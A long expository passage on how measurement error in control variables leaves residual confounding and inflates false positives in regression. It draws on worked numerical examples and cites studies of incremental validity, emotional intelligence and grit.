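As the Head Start debate showed, error in a control doesn't bias the estimate if whoever assigns the treatment relies only on the recorded value. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassified confounding variable* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. Doctors decide whether to start HIV patients on the drug zidovudine based on their CD4 count, a count of immune cells in the blood. The count contains error, but doctors act on the reported number, so adjusting for that number is enough.

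They contrast this with a study of influenza vaccination and death among elderly people. A doctor can see how frail a patient is, but the researcher has only a rough indicator of frailty from medical records. Suppose half of the patients are frail, and doctors vaccinate 80% of the frail and 20% of the others. Under their formulas, an indicator that correctly identifies 90% of frail patients and 95% of the others still leaves 37% of the confounding. Inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to people whose treatment was unusual for their recorded characteristics, also leaves 37% here. Nab and colleagues find that weighting and regression can leave different amounts of bias, but always in the same direction.

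Many decisions fall between these two cases. If a doctor considers both the recorded CD4 count and how ill the patient looks, adjusting for the count will miss the influence of the patient's appearance on the decision.

### Errors that depend on other variables

Suppose smoking raises a disease score by 1 point per standard deviation and drinking has no effect on it. The two habits correlate at 0.5, so the unadjusted slope for drinking is 0.5. If self-reported smoking has only classical error and a reliability of 0.8, adjusting for it lowers the slope to 0.125.

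Now suppose the error is differential, so that for the same true amount of smoking, each additional standard deviation of drinking lowers the reported amount by half a standard deviation. Heavy drinkers smoke more, but they underreport it by enough that reported smoking no longer correlates with drinking, and adjusting for it leaves the slope at 0.5. If they understate their smoking by 0.6 standard deviations instead, adjustment raises the slope to 0.575, which is worse than not adjusting. If they overstate it by 0.5, the slope falls to −0.25 and drinking appears to protect against the disease.

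A proxy also misleads when its errors depend on the outcome. For example, if illness changes how people recall their past smoking, their reports contain information about the illness, and adjusting for those reports partly adjusts for the illness itself.

Errors in two measures can also correlate. Someone who understates their smoking may understate their drinking as well. Suppose both reports have a reliability of 0.8, and the error in each is independent of the true habits. The unadjusted slope for reported drinking is 0.40. Brunner and Austin's formula gives an adjusted slope of 0.18 if the errors correlate at −0.5, 0.10 if they are independent, 0 if they correlate at 0.5, and −0.07 if they correlate at 0.8. When the measures are equally reliable, the bias vanishes if the errors correlate as strongly as the true habits do, and changes sign if they correlate more strongly. Yu and colleagues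 cite a review that describes seven ways that even non-differential error can push estimates away from zero.

### Error in the predictor and bias amplification

Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019) warn in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left* that stronger controls make measurement error in the predictor more damaging. They cite Zvi Griliches, who showed in 1977 that modest errors in reported schooling might explain why estimates of schooling's effect on wages change when researchers add controls.

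Suppose reported schooling has a reliability of 0.9 and the true effect of schooling on wages is 1. Without controls, attenuation reduces the estimate to 0.90. The analyst then adds a perfectly measured control that correlates with true schooling but has no effect on wages, so there is no confounding to remove. The control removes some of the true variation in schooling but none of the reporting error, so error makes up more of what is left and the attenuation gets worse. The estimate falls to 0.82 if the control's correlation with true schooling is 0.7, and to 0.63 if it is 0.9.

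Adjustment can amplify confounding in a similar way. In a study of school vouchers, the result of a voucher lottery might predict who attends a private school but have no other link to test scores. Suppose the lottery result correlates at 0.7 with attendance, and parents' ambition, an unmeasured confounder, correlates at 0.5 with attendance. If ambition raises scores by 1 unit per standard deviation, the unadjusted bias is 0.5. Adjusting for the lottery result removes 49% of the variance in attendance, all of it unrelated to ambition, so the bias rises to 0.5/0.51, or 0.98. A proxy may have partly the same effect if it correlates with the predictor for reasons unrelated to the confounder.

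Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, rewrite the residual-bias formula so that part of it depends only on recorded data:

bias = γ × var(e) × [slope of X on W / variance of X that W leaves unexplained]

Here γ is the confounder's effect, e is the error in the proxy W, and X is the predictor. An analyst can compute the ratio in brackets, and the larger it is, the more bias a given amount of error in the proxy causes. The paper's two hypothetical studies report similar effects, similar standard errors and nearly identical results on a standard test of sensitivity to unmeasured confounding. But in one study the covariate predicts the exposure much more strongly, which makes that study more vulnerable to error in the proxy.

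Dalal and colleagues apply the ratio to smoking in US health surveys, using a poverty index as the proxy for socioeconomic status. Age, race, education and poverty predicted smoking more accurately in 2015–16 than in 1971–74. The C-statistic, the chance that a model gives a random smoker a higher predicted probability of smoking than a random non-smoker, rose from 0.61 for men and 0.65 for women to about 0.70 for both. They conclude that estimates of the link between smoking and lung cancer are more sensitive to confounding in recent data.

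The C-statistics support this, but the ratios are harder to trust. For men, the 95% interval moved from around zero, with a lower end of −0.0008, to between −0.350 and −0.215. A shift by a factor of hundreds seems too large for such a modest improvement in prediction. Much of it could come from a change in the poverty index's units between the surveys, though the direction of the shift may still be right.

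### Several noisy controls

With one confounder and classical measurement error, an adjusted estimate can have the wrong sign and still be closer to the truth than the unadjusted estimate. In Brunner and Austin's simulation where the adjusted estimate had the wrong sign, the unadjusted estimate would have been even further off.

That reassurance no longer holds with several confounders. Suppose a disease score rises by 0.2 per standard deviation of drinking, rises by 1 per standard deviation of smoking, and falls by 1 per standard deviation of income. Smoking and income each correlate at 0.5 with drinking and are independent of each other. Their confounding cancels, so the unadjusted slope for drinking is the correct 0.2. An analyst then adjusts for both, using measures with reliabilities of 0.9 for smoking and 0.4 for income. Because smoking is measured better, adjustment removes most of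 its confounding but much less of the confounding from income. The slope becomes −0.17, which makes drinking look beneficial when it is harmful.

Brunner and Austin describe the general pattern with more than two predictors as complex, because error in each measure can weaken or strengthen the apparent effects of the others. The direction of the bias depends on all the reliabilities and correlations together, so adding another good control to an incomplete set can move an estimate away from the truth.

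### When a coefficient shrinks

In *Adding a Variable Measured with Error to a Regression*, the economist Miles Kimball expected a coefficient that shrinks under partial control to shrink much further under full control. With classical error, how much further it falls depends on the control's reliability. Adjusting for heat ratings lowered the ice cream coefficient from 0.49 to 0.37. If we knew only those two numbers and the correlation of 0.44 between ratings and sales, the coefficient under full control would be 0.32 if the ratings' reliability were 0.8, 0.24 if it were 0.6, and zero if it were 0.4. Kimball recommends reporting such a range when the control's reliability is unknown.

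The inference fails when the error is differential. In the example where drinkers overstated their smoking, adjusting for the reported smoking lowered the slope from 0.5 to −0.25, but replacing the reports with accurate data would have raised it to zero.

Better control may also lower a predictor's coefficient further, as predicted, for reasons other than confounding. If the predictor is noisy, better control may worsen attenuation. Pei and colleagues also mention Griliches's suggestion that schooling may itself improve the test scores that researchers use to control for ability. Better control for those scores would then remove more of schooling's real effect.

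In logistic regression, adding a control can also change the coefficients when there is no confounding. Suppose a randomised treatment multiplies the odds of recovery by 4 in each of two equally large groups, whose recovery rates without treatment are 20% and 80%. Across both groups, recovery rises from 50% to 72%, an odds ratio of only 2.6. Adding the group to the regression raises the ratio to 4, even though randomisation had ruled out confounding. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* reports that, for this reason, the change in a coefficient can understate or overstate the confounding removed by the control.

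### When a coefficient barely moves

Researchers often add a control to a regression and take a stable coefficient as evidence that the result is sound. Pei and colleagues call this the coefficient comparison test and argue that it is weak when the control is noisy. With classical measurement error, the share of the bias that survives adjustment, θ, equals noise's share of the variance in the control that the predictor doesn't explain. If θ is 0.85, adding the control moves the coefficient by only 15% of the full bias.

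They recommend putting the control on the left of the regression equation instead, as the outcome, with the predictor on the right. This balancing test checks whether people with different values of the predictor also differ in the control. With the noisy control as the outcome, classical error makes the test less precise but does not bias δ, the slope of the confounder on the predictor.

The balancing test is more powerful because it has to detect only one relationship. For the coefficient to move, the control must be related to both the predictor and the outcome. In large samples, the t-statistics, which measure each estimate against its standard error, satisfy

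1/t²(change) = 1/t²(balance) + 1/t²(control)

where t(control) tests the control's own coefficient in the outcome regression. If the balancing test gives t = 4 and the control has t = 2, both are significant at the 5% level, but the change in the coefficient has t = 1.8 and is not. Measurement error hurts t(control) most, since it both shrinks the control's coefficient and adds noise to the regression.

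Pei and colleagues calculated the power of both tests for samples of 100. Without measurement error, the two had almost equal power. With θ at 0.85, the coefficient comparison test detected confounding at most 65% of the time over the range they studied, while the balancing test detected it almost every time once δ reached about 2. In simulations with the same measurement error but no confounding, the comparison test rejected in barely more than 1% of samples, well below the nominal 5%.

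The advantage narrows when the recorded variable captures only one component of the confounder. When the researchers added four controls at once, all related to the predictor and measured without error, the comparison test was more powerful.

They then applied both tests to data on 1,773 American men. Each additional year of schooling was associated with about 6.1% higher hourly wages, after controlling for a test of knowledge about jobs and several background variables. The table shows the results of adding three rough measures of family background.

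| Added variable | Estimated return to schooling | p-value for the change | p-value of the balancing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0609 | – | – |
| Mother's education | 0.0596 | 0.161 | below 0.001 |
| Library card at age 14 | 0.0608 | 0.651 | 0.025 |
| Body height | 0.0603 | 0.156 | 0.079 |

The estimated return to schooling hardly changed, and none of the changes was significant at the 5% level. But men with an additional year of schooling had mothers with, on average, a quarter of a year more education. A joint test of all three variables rejected balance, with a p-value of almost zero.

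Pei and colleagues suspect that such variables capture only a minor part of family background, and consider 0.7 or 0.85 reasonable values for θ. If the error in mother's education were classical, the drop of 0.0013 would correspond to a full drop of 0.004 or 0.009, and the return would be 5.7% or 5.2%. These figures are only a rough guide, because mother's education leaves out other parts of family background that may affect wages differently.

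A failed balancing test shows that the groups differ but does not measure the resulting bias. An imbalance matters only if the variable, or whatever it stands for, affects the outcome. In a small sample, a passed test is also weak evidence of balance. Yu and colleagues quote a claim from a study of drug-resistant tuberculosis that most differences between patients in different countries were not significantly associated with resistance and "therefore, could not confound the association". But a real association can easily miss significance and still be strong enough to bias the result.

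Differential error can cause both tests to miss confounding. When drinkers understate their smoking by half a standard deviation, reported smoking is the same on average at every level of drinking, so the balancing test passes. Adding reported smoking to the regression does not change the coefficient of drinking, even though that coefficient is entirely due to smoking.

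## Incremental validity: showing that one measure adds to another

Researchers also run these regressions to show that a new measure is worth having. A psychologist who has written a test of emotional intelligence, for example, needs to show that it improves predictions of job performance based on the intelligence and personality tests employers already use. Psychologists call this property incremental validity. When Westfall and Yarkoni searched Google Scholar for the phrase together with "psychology" in January 2016, they got more than 18,000 results, nearly 500 with the phrase in the title. They argue that researchers make the same claim implicitly whenever they report that an effect remains "after controlling for" a confounder.

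### Scores and constructs

A claim of incremental validity can be about scores or about constructs. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest set a requirement about scores, that a new test show an "increment in predictive efficiency" beyond established measures. Antonakis and Dietz (2011), in *Looking for Validity or Testing It?*, still treat this as the decisive test for a new measure. But researchers usually want to claim that a construct predicts an outcome after accounting for other, overlapping constructs, as Hayes (2021) describes in *R-squared change in structural equation models with latent variables and missing data*.

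Let V be the score on a new test of construct X, and let W be the score on an established test of construct Z. The score V has incremental validity if, in the whole population, b differs from zero in

Y = a + bV + cW + error

The construct X has incremental validity if τ differs from zero in

Y = a′ + τX + γZ + u

Suppose a school gives its pupils two forms of the same vocabulary test. Pupils' true vocabulary correlates at 0.5 with their grades, and each form has a reliability of 0.8, with independent errors. The first form explains 20% of the variance in grades, and the two together explain 22.2%. The second form therefore has incremental validity as a score, even though it measures nothing new, because the two forms together measure vocabulary more accurately than one does.

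### The argument for predictive utility

The most common argument for incremental validity is what Westfall and Yarkoni call the argument for predictive utility. Epidemiologists use it when they conclude that processed meat raises the risk of colorectal cancer because the association survives a long list of controls. Neuroscientists use it when they claim that brain scans predict who will give up smoking beyond what people say about themselves. Written out in full, the argument is:

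1. V still predicts Y in a regression that contains W.
2. V measures X, and W measures Z.
3. Comparing people with the same W amounts to comparing people with the same Z.
4. Therefore X predicts Y beyond Z.

Researchers rarely state the third premise, and it is false when W contains error.

The null hypothesis is that X and Y have a partial correlation of zero given Z, and the test is the usual t-test of b. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and X, Z and Y each have a variance of 1. In the notation of the residual-bias formula, with κ as the reliability of V and λ as that of W, the numerator of the partial correlation between V and Y is

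γδ√κ − δ√(κλ) × γ√λ = γδ√κ(1 − λ)

This is zero if the control is perfect, or if Z is unrelated to X or to Y. Otherwise, the test finds a nonexistent contribution more than 5% of the time, unless V is pure noise.

Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the false-positive rate for settings ranging from small laboratory experiments with strong effects to population surveys with weak ones. In each row of the table, Z has correlation r with both X and Y, and both tests have the same reliability.

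| Sample size | r | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The false-positive rate rises with sample size because the false effect stays the same while its standard error shrinks. When r is 0.3 and the reliability is 0.4, the false partial correlation is 0.035. The t-statistic then averages about 0.035 × √n, which is 0.6 for 300 people, 1.9 for 3,000 and 6.1 for 30,000. These values give false-positive rates of about 9%, 48% and almost 100%. The table understates this growth because r is lower in its larger samples.

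The high rates at the bottom of the table come from tiny effects. A partial correlation of 0.035 accounts for about 0.1% of the remaining variance in the outcome, and in the last row the false partial correlation is only 0.015. A reader who looks at effect size as well as significance would see that there is little to explain. The false partial correlation in the first row is much larger, at 0.15, but a sample of 30 is usually too small to detect it.

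The numerator also explains why the peak occurs at moderate reliability when both tests are equally reliable. With κ equal to λ, the numerator is proportional to √λ(1 − λ). The factor √λ is small for noisy tests, and 1 − λ is small for accurate ones. Their product is largest at a reliability of one third, though strong correlations between the variables move the peak of the partial correlation to a somewhat higher reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni report that the false-positive rate typically peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, a range that includes many single survey questions.

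### Brunner and Austin's proof and simulations

In a section titled "Almost Sure Disaster", Brunner and Austin proved that the false-positive rate of the usual test tends to 1 as the sample grows. In their setup, the outcome depends on Z alone, and an analyst regresses it on V and W. The estimated slope of V is a function of the sample variances and covariances. As the sample grows, these converge to their population values, so the slope converges to the residual bias.

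The slope's standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error, grows without limit and the p-value goes to zero. The proof assumes that the residual bias is nonzero, which rules out a confounder with no effect on the outcome and the special case where correlated errors exactly cancel the confounding.

To find out how fast this happens, they simulated every combination of the following:

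- five sample sizes from 50 to 1,000
- five correlations between the constructs, from 0 to 0.9
- three strengths of the confounder, which explained 25%, 50% or 75% of the variance in the outcome
- five reliabilities from 0.5 to 0.95 for each of the two measures
- four distributions, including one with heavy tails and one that was also skewed

This gave 7,500 conditions. Brunner and Austin generated 10,000 data sets for each, or 75 million in total, and in every data set they tested a predictor that had no effect. The table shows some of the results for normal distributions when both measures had a reliability of 0.90, which they say social scientists would consider impressively high. The column labels in their published table give different correlations from their description of the design. The table here uses the correlations from the description because the results fit those.

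| Variance in Y from the confounder | Sample size | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 25% | 250 | 5% | 14% | 25% |
| 25% | 1,000 | 7% | 41% | 74% |
| 50% | 100 | 6% | 15% | 28% |
| 50% | 250 | 6% | 31% | 59% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 12% | 83% | 99% |
| 75% | 100 | 7% | 31% | 60% |
| 75% | 250 | 9% | 65% | 94% |
| 75% | 1,000 | 22% | 100% | 100% |

When the constructs were uncorrelated, the rate stayed at about 5%. It was also close to 5% in many conditions with a correlation of 0.25, so a weakly related control with a reliability of 0.9 does little harm in samples of a few hundred. The rate becomes a serious problem when the constructs overlap strongly, which is when researchers argue about whether a new construct adds anything. The shape of the distribution made almost no difference, with an average rate across all conditions of 37% for the skewed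 distribution and 38% for the other three.

Smaller simulations gave similar results for other kinds of regression. Brunner and Austin gave the constructs a correlation of 0.9, the control a reliability of 0.5 and the tested measure a reliability of 0.95. Logistic regression detected a nonexistent effect in 957 of 1,000 data sets with 250 observations each. Cox regression, which medical researchers use for survival times, detected one in 994 of 1,000 data sets with only 100 observations each. Brunner and Austin chose these values to produce such errors, so the counts do not indicate how often published studies make them.

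In one simulation, Brunner and Austin used two correlated binary factors and gave the recorded control the wrong value in 40% of cases. Comparing group averages produced 995 false findings in 1,000 data sets. They then tested a remedy that some researchers try, discarding observations until every combination of recorded values was equally common. This removed the correlation between the recorded factors, but they still got 919 false findings because the true factors remained correlated.

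### The argument for separable constructs

Researchers also use regression to argue that two constructs are distinct. If each score predicts the outcome after controlling for the other, they conclude that the tests measure different things that matter independently. Social psychologists have used this argument to distinguish explicit attitudes, which people report, from implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from tasks such as timed word sorting. Part of their evidence is that each kind of measure improves predictions of how people vote when added to the other. Supporters of "multiple intelligences" similarly point to tests that each add to the prediction of school performance.

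This argument wrongly assumes that if V and W measured the same construct, one would be redundant once the other was in the regression. The two forms of the vocabulary test measure the same construct, yet neither is redundant, because each helps correct the other's errors.

The null hypothesis is that at least one of the constructs adds nothing to the other. This is true if they are the same construct, or if they are distinct but only one matters. The test rejects the null hypothesis if both coefficients are significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often this happens when both scores measure a single construct. With a reliability of 0.8 for both scores and a correlation of 0.5 between the construct and the outcome, the false-positive rate passes 65% by the time the sample reaches 300.

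In the vocabulary example, each form has a partial correlation of 0.17 with grades after controlling for the other, so in samples of 300 pupils each coefficient is significant about 83% of the time, and both are significant in roughly 65% of samples. With 1,000 pupils, both would almost always be significant, and a researcher could report two separate vocabulary abilities. Requiring two significant results is a strict test only when the sample is small and the scores are highly reliable, because the scores are then so similar that the regression cannot separate their contributions. The false-positive rate can then fall below 1%.

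Modelling measurement error does not settle whether one measure adds to another if the model leaves out a plausible alternative. The blog post *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes* criticises a published model of discriminatory behaviour that includes one factor behind several implicit measures and another behind several explicit ones. The model omits a general racial attitude that influences both sets of measures, although the two sets are highly correlated. If such an attitude exists, the post argues, the claim that implicit measures add to explicit ones could be wrong.

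### The argument that a new measure is better

A third use of the regression is to promote a new measure of a construct over an old one. The researcher enters both scores together, finds that only the new one is significant, and concludes that it is the better measure. Westfall and Yarkoni's example is the Experience of Shame Scale. Its developers supported it partly by showing that it predicted depressive symptoms in a regression that also included an older shame questionnaire, which did not predict them.

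The null hypothesis is that the two measures' constructs have equal partial correlations with the outcome. The researcher rejects it when one coefficient is significant and the other is not. This inference is mistaken even with perfect measurement, because one coefficient can fall just above the threshold and the other just below it. Suppose the new scale has a coefficient of 0.20 and the old one 0.12, each with a standard error of 0.08. The t-statistics are 2.5 and 1.5, so only the new scale is significant. But if the two scales correlate at 0.4, the difference of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.13 and is far from significant.

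The false-positive rate is highest when each coefficient has a 50% chance of reaching significance. If the two estimates were independent, exactly one would then be significant half of the time. But when the scores correlate positively, the estimates correlate negatively, because attributing more of the outcome to one score means attributing less to the other. This makes it more common for exactly one to be significant. With scores that correlate at 0.4, the maximum false-positive rate is about 63%. Westfall and Yarkoni report that the maximum is typically between 50% and 65%. By symmetry, half of these false findings favour the new measure.

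In very large samples the rate falls towards zero, because both coefficients will be significant if the equal partial correlations are not zero. A real difference between the measures also becomes hard to find in such samples, because the weaker measure is significant too. The correct procedure is to test the difference between the coefficients directly.

However, a direct test still compares scores. Suppose a new scale with a reliability of 0.9 and an older one with a reliability of 0.7 measure exactly the same construct, with independent errors. When both are expressed in the construct's units, the new scale gets a coefficient nearly four times as large. It is the more precise measure, but perhaps only because it has more items, and its larger coefficient is no reason to think that it captures an aspect of shame that the older scale missed.

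### Prediction and estimation

These errors don't affect someone who only wants to predict. A university that forecasts grades from two tests can use both if together they predict new applicants' grades better than either does alone, whatever the tests measure. The coefficients estimated from the noisy scores are the right ones to use, because the university will have scores with the same kind of noise when it makes its decisions. According to Westfall and Yarkoni, the mistake is to treat a conclusion about scores as a conclusion about the constructs they are meant to measure.

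Even so, a practical decision can depend on which construct a measure captures. The second vocabulary form raised the explained variance from 20% to 22.2%, but the school could have gotten the same increase by doubling the length of the first form. If the school believed that the second form measured a separate ability, it might start teaching that ability, with no reason to expect this to improve grades.

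In *Problems with “incremental validity”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to framing the problem in terms of false positives. He does not believe that effects are ever exactly zero, so he thinks it is a mistake to sort predictors into those that matter and those that don't. He still considers the message important for researchers who use significance tests, and agrees that controlling for a noisy measure leaves some confounding.

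In a comment on the post, Yarkoni largely agreed, writing that Type I errors don't really exist in psychology. He and Westfall had kept to significance testing because attacking more than one statistical dogma at a time "seems like a good way to get ignored".

Estimating effects instead of testing them does not avoid the bias. Westfall and Yarkoni's estimates averaged 0.22 when the true partial correlation was 0.01. A larger sample would make that result look more convincing, since with 10,000 people instead of 100, a typical 95% interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.24. In a Bayesian analysis that ignores the measurement error, a prior that favours small effects pulls the estimate towards zero, but its influence fades as data accumulate, and the estimate approaches the biased value.

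Gelman and Yarkoni disagree more about the remedy. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, a family of methods that represents constructs and measurement error explicitly. Gelman supports models with unobserved variables, but thinks researchers often make things worse by using them to separate influences that their data cannot separate. He expects part of the solution to be giving up some of the questions researchers have traditionally asked. Yarkoni replied that he had disliked structural equation modelling too, until Westfall persuaded him that his objection was to how people commonly use it. He added that a proper analysis will often show that researchers are further from a simple explanation than they thought.

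### Emotional intelligence

In 2010 Warwick, Nettelbeck and Ward published a test called the Ability Emotional Intelligence Measure. It produces a consensus score, which compares a person's answers with the most common ones, and a confidence score, which reflects how sure the person is of them. The developers tested 272 people and concluded that the measure predicted grades and other outcomes beyond what cognitive ability and personality predicted. For example, people with higher consensus scores were less lonely.

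Antonakis and Dietz reanalysed the data. The consensus score had a reliability of 0.70 and overlapped heavily with cognitive ability. In a regression that also contained personality and empathy, cognitive ability predicted the consensus score with a standardised coefficient of 0.51, which rose to 0.69 when they corrected for measurement error. They then used an errors-in-variables correction, which accounts for each measure's reliability, to test whether the two emotional intelligence scores improved predictions of grades, stress, loneliness or well-being. They found no significant improvement for any of the four outcomes.

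A second article, *More on Testing for Validity Instead of Looking for It*, examined the loneliness result in a series of models that each also controlled for cognitive ability and included the confidence score.

| Other controls | Coefficient of the consensus score |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism, conscientiousness (the original model) | −0.13 |
| Neuroticism, extraversion | −0.10 |
| Neuroticism, extraversion, empathy | −0.06 |
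| All five personality traits, empathy | −0.04 |
| All five personality traits, empathy, with correction for measurement error | 0.08 |

Only the first coefficient was significant at the 5% level. Most of the apparent effect disappeared when Antonakis and Dietz added controls that the original model had left out, before any correction for measurement error. The most obvious omission was extraversion, which correlated at −0.49 with loneliness.

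The evidence for an increment was also weak in the original model. A joint test of the two emotional intelligence scores gave F = 2.96, just short of significance at the 5% level. Allowing for uneven scatter in the data lowered F to 2.63, and also correcting for measurement error lowered it to 1.74.

Antonakis and Dietz concluded that the test is invalid, but their results support only the weaker conclusion that the data do not show the claimed increment. The corrected coefficient of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.1, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.29 and barely includes the original estimate. The developers acknowledged that they had overstated their case and had not foreseen the problems that measurement error can cause, and they withdrew the test.

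Claims about a better-known test have a similar problem. In *Convergent, discriminant, and incremental validity of competing measures of emotional intelligence*, Brackett and Mayer (2003) reported that the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test was still predictive after they controlled for personality and verbal intelligence. But according to Antonakis and Dietz, a 2004 study by Schulte, Ree and Carretta found that personality, intelligence and gender together had a reliability-corrected correlation of 0.81 with scores on this test.

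If we treat those controls as a single confounder that has a reliability of 0.8 and correlates 0.81 with a predictor measured without error, the residual-bias formula implies that 42% of the confounding remains after adjustment. This estimate is rough because the controls differ in reliability and in how they relate to each outcome. Still, it suggests that an ordinary regression could easily find that this test adds predictive value when the underlying ability adds none.

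### Grit

Grit is the tendency to persevere with long-term goals and keep the same interests over time. Its advocates say it predicts success at school and work, while critics regard it as a new name for conscientiousness, an established personality trait that covers being organised, productive and responsible. In *Much ado about grit*, Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017) combined results from 88 samples totalling 66,807 people and found a correlation of 0.84 between grit and conscientiousness. They largely dismissed grit as a repackaging of the older trait, though they saw some use in its perseverance component.

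Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020), in *New wine in an old bottle?*, examined the two components of grit separately. They asked about 1,200 German adults three questions on perseverance, three on consistency of interests and twelve on conscientiousness, and estimated the correlations between the constructs behind the answers. Perseverance correlated at 0.94 with productiveness, a component of conscientiousness. Their questions are also similar, since one perseverance item is "I am a hard worker" and a productiveness item asks whether people are efficient and get things done. Consistency of interests was more distinct, and its highest correlation with any part of conscientiousness was 0.81.

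The perseverance and productiveness scores would correlate much less strongly than the constructs, because their reliabilities were only 0.57 and 0.73. Multiplying the constructs' correlation of 0.94 by the square root of each reliability gives a correlation of 0.61 between the scores. A researcher who saw only this figure could reasonably conclude that the scores measure two related but separate traits.

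An ordinary regression could then seem to confirm the distinction. Suppose productiveness correlates at 0.3 with some measure of success, and perseverance adds nothing to the prediction. With these reliabilities, perseverance scores would still have a partial correlation of about 0.07 with success after controlling for productiveness scores. In a sample of 1,200 people, that correlation would be statistically significant about three times in four.

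Published findings on whether grit adds to conscientiousness are mixed. Schmidt and colleagues cite studies that found an increment for career success and exercise, and others that found none for school and university grades. They note that most such studies used short questionnaires that gave a single score for conscientiousness, which they argue hides differences between its components. A short questionnaire is also likely to be a noisy control, so some of the positive findings may be false in the way that Westfall and Yarkoni describe. In Schmidt and colleagues' own data, the components of grit and those of conscientiousness had correlations of similar size and direction with income, education, health and life satisfaction.

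## Correcting a regression for known or estimated error

An analyst who knows how much error a control variable contains can correct the regression to remove the bias the error causes. Most corrections need a figure for the amount of error, which may come from repeated measurements, an earlier study or an assumption.

### The moment correction

A regression of Y on X and W finds the slopes b and c that solve two equations:

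var(X) × b + cov(X, W) × c = cov(X, Y)

cov(X, W) × b + var(W) × c = cov(W, Y)

Classical error in W inflates only var(W) among these quantities. The moment correction subtracts the error variance, (1 − λ) × var(W), from var(W) and solves the equations again. In *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect Robust to Confounder Classical Measurement Error*, Miles, Schwartz and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) trace an early version of this correction to Cochran and Rubin, who worked out the bias in 1973.

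Suppose the predictor and the confounder correlate at δ = 0.7, the confounder's effect is γ = 0.5, the predictor has no effect, and the control has a reliability of 0.8. With X and Z scaled to a variance of 1, the variance of W is 1.25 and the equations are

1.00b + 0.70c = 0.35

0.70b + 1.25c = 0.50

Without correction, the regression gives coefficients of b = 0.115 on X and c = 0.336 on the mismeasured control, even though X has no effect. Error accounts for 0.2 of the control's variance of 1.25, so the error variance is 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25. Subtracting it leaves a variance of 1.00, and solving again gives the true values, b = 0 and c = 0.5.

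If X also contains error, the analyst subtracts its error variance from var(X). If the errors in X and W are correlated, the analyst subtracts the covariance of the errors from cov(X, W). In general, the analyst subtracts the covariance matrix of the errors from the covariance matrix of the predictors, and so needs a value for every nonzero entry in the error matrix.

The correction depends on how accurate those figures are. The table shows the result in the example when the true reliability is 0.8 but the analyst assumes another value.

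| Assumed reliability | Slope of X | Slope of the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.115 | 0.336 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.402 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | −0.114 | 0.662 |
| 0.5 | −0.972 | 1.889 |

Assuming a reliability of 0.9 removes only 40% of the bias. Assuming 0.7 overcorrects, leaving a spurious negative effect as large as the spurious positive effect the analyst set out to remove. The lower the assumed reliability, the more each further reduction changes the estimate. A reliability below 0.39, the squared correlation between X and W, is impossible because it implies a correlation above 1 between X and Z.

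Borrowing a reliability from another study can cause this kind of mistake. Suppose a test manual gives a reliability of 0.8 for the general population, where the construct has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25. If the analyst studies a group in which the construct has half that variance and the error variance is the same, the reliability is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67. Error variance carries over between populations better than reliability does.

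### Testing against the expected adjusted effect

An analyst can also keep the ordinary regression and change the value against which to test its slope. Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, calculate the standardised slope that X should have if the confounder explains everything. In terms of correlations between the recorded variables, it is

E = r(XW) × r(YW) × (1 − λ) / [λ × (1 − r(XW)²)]

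In the example, r(XW) is 0.626 and r(YW) is 0.447, which gives E = 0.115, the false slope found above. The test divides the difference between the observed slope and E by the slope's standard error. A significant result means the association is stronger than residual confounding alone would produce.

In one of their simulations, 500 people had true scores on X and Y that each correlated at 0.5 with the confounder. The measures of X and Y had a reliability of 0.8, and the measure of the confounder had a reliability of 0.4. The estimated false-positive rate was 78% for the usual test and 2.7% for the new one. The new test needed a true effect of 0.18 to reach 80% power, while the usual test needed 0.003 because it was already significant most of the time with no effect.

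The 2.7% is probably too low. Sorjonen and colleagues read both rates off logistic curves that they had fitted to simulations with many different true effects. Their test also treats E as known, although E is estimated from the same sample as the slope and has sampling error. For normally distributed data, a direct large-sample calculation gives false-positive rates of about 84% for the usual test and 11% for theirs. That is still a large improvement, but an analyst who wants a 5% rate needs a standard error that accounts for the error in E.

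In a follow-up, *The new accounting for expected adjusted effect test*, Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2021) examined how often each test's results would be right. Suppose one in ten tested hypotheses is true, with an effect of 0.4, the confounder correlates at 0.6 with both variables, and each study has 500 people. Then 23% of significant results are right with the usual test and 89% with the new one. But non-significant results can be less trustworthy with the new test. With 100 people, a confounder that correlates at 0.85 and nine in ten hypotheses true, a non-significant result is right 84% of the time with the usual test and 15% with the new one.

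### Required reliability

When the reliability is unknown, an analyst can turn the question round and calculate how reliable the control would have to be for the finding to survive. After the moment correction, the slope of X has the same sign as

r(XY) − r(XW) × r(YW) / λ

For a positive association, this is above zero only if λ exceeds

required reliability = r(XW) × r(YW) / r(XY)

All three correlations come from the recorded data. Classical error in X or Y does not affect the result, because it shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. In the ice cream example, heat ratings correlate at 0.443 with both sales and deaths, which correlate with each other at 0.49. The required reliability is 0.443²/0.49, or 0.4. The ratings have that reliability, so heat can account for the whole association.

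Sorjonen and colleagues publish a stricter version:

required reliability = r(XW) × r(YW) / [L × (1 − r(XW)²) + r(XW) × r(YW)]

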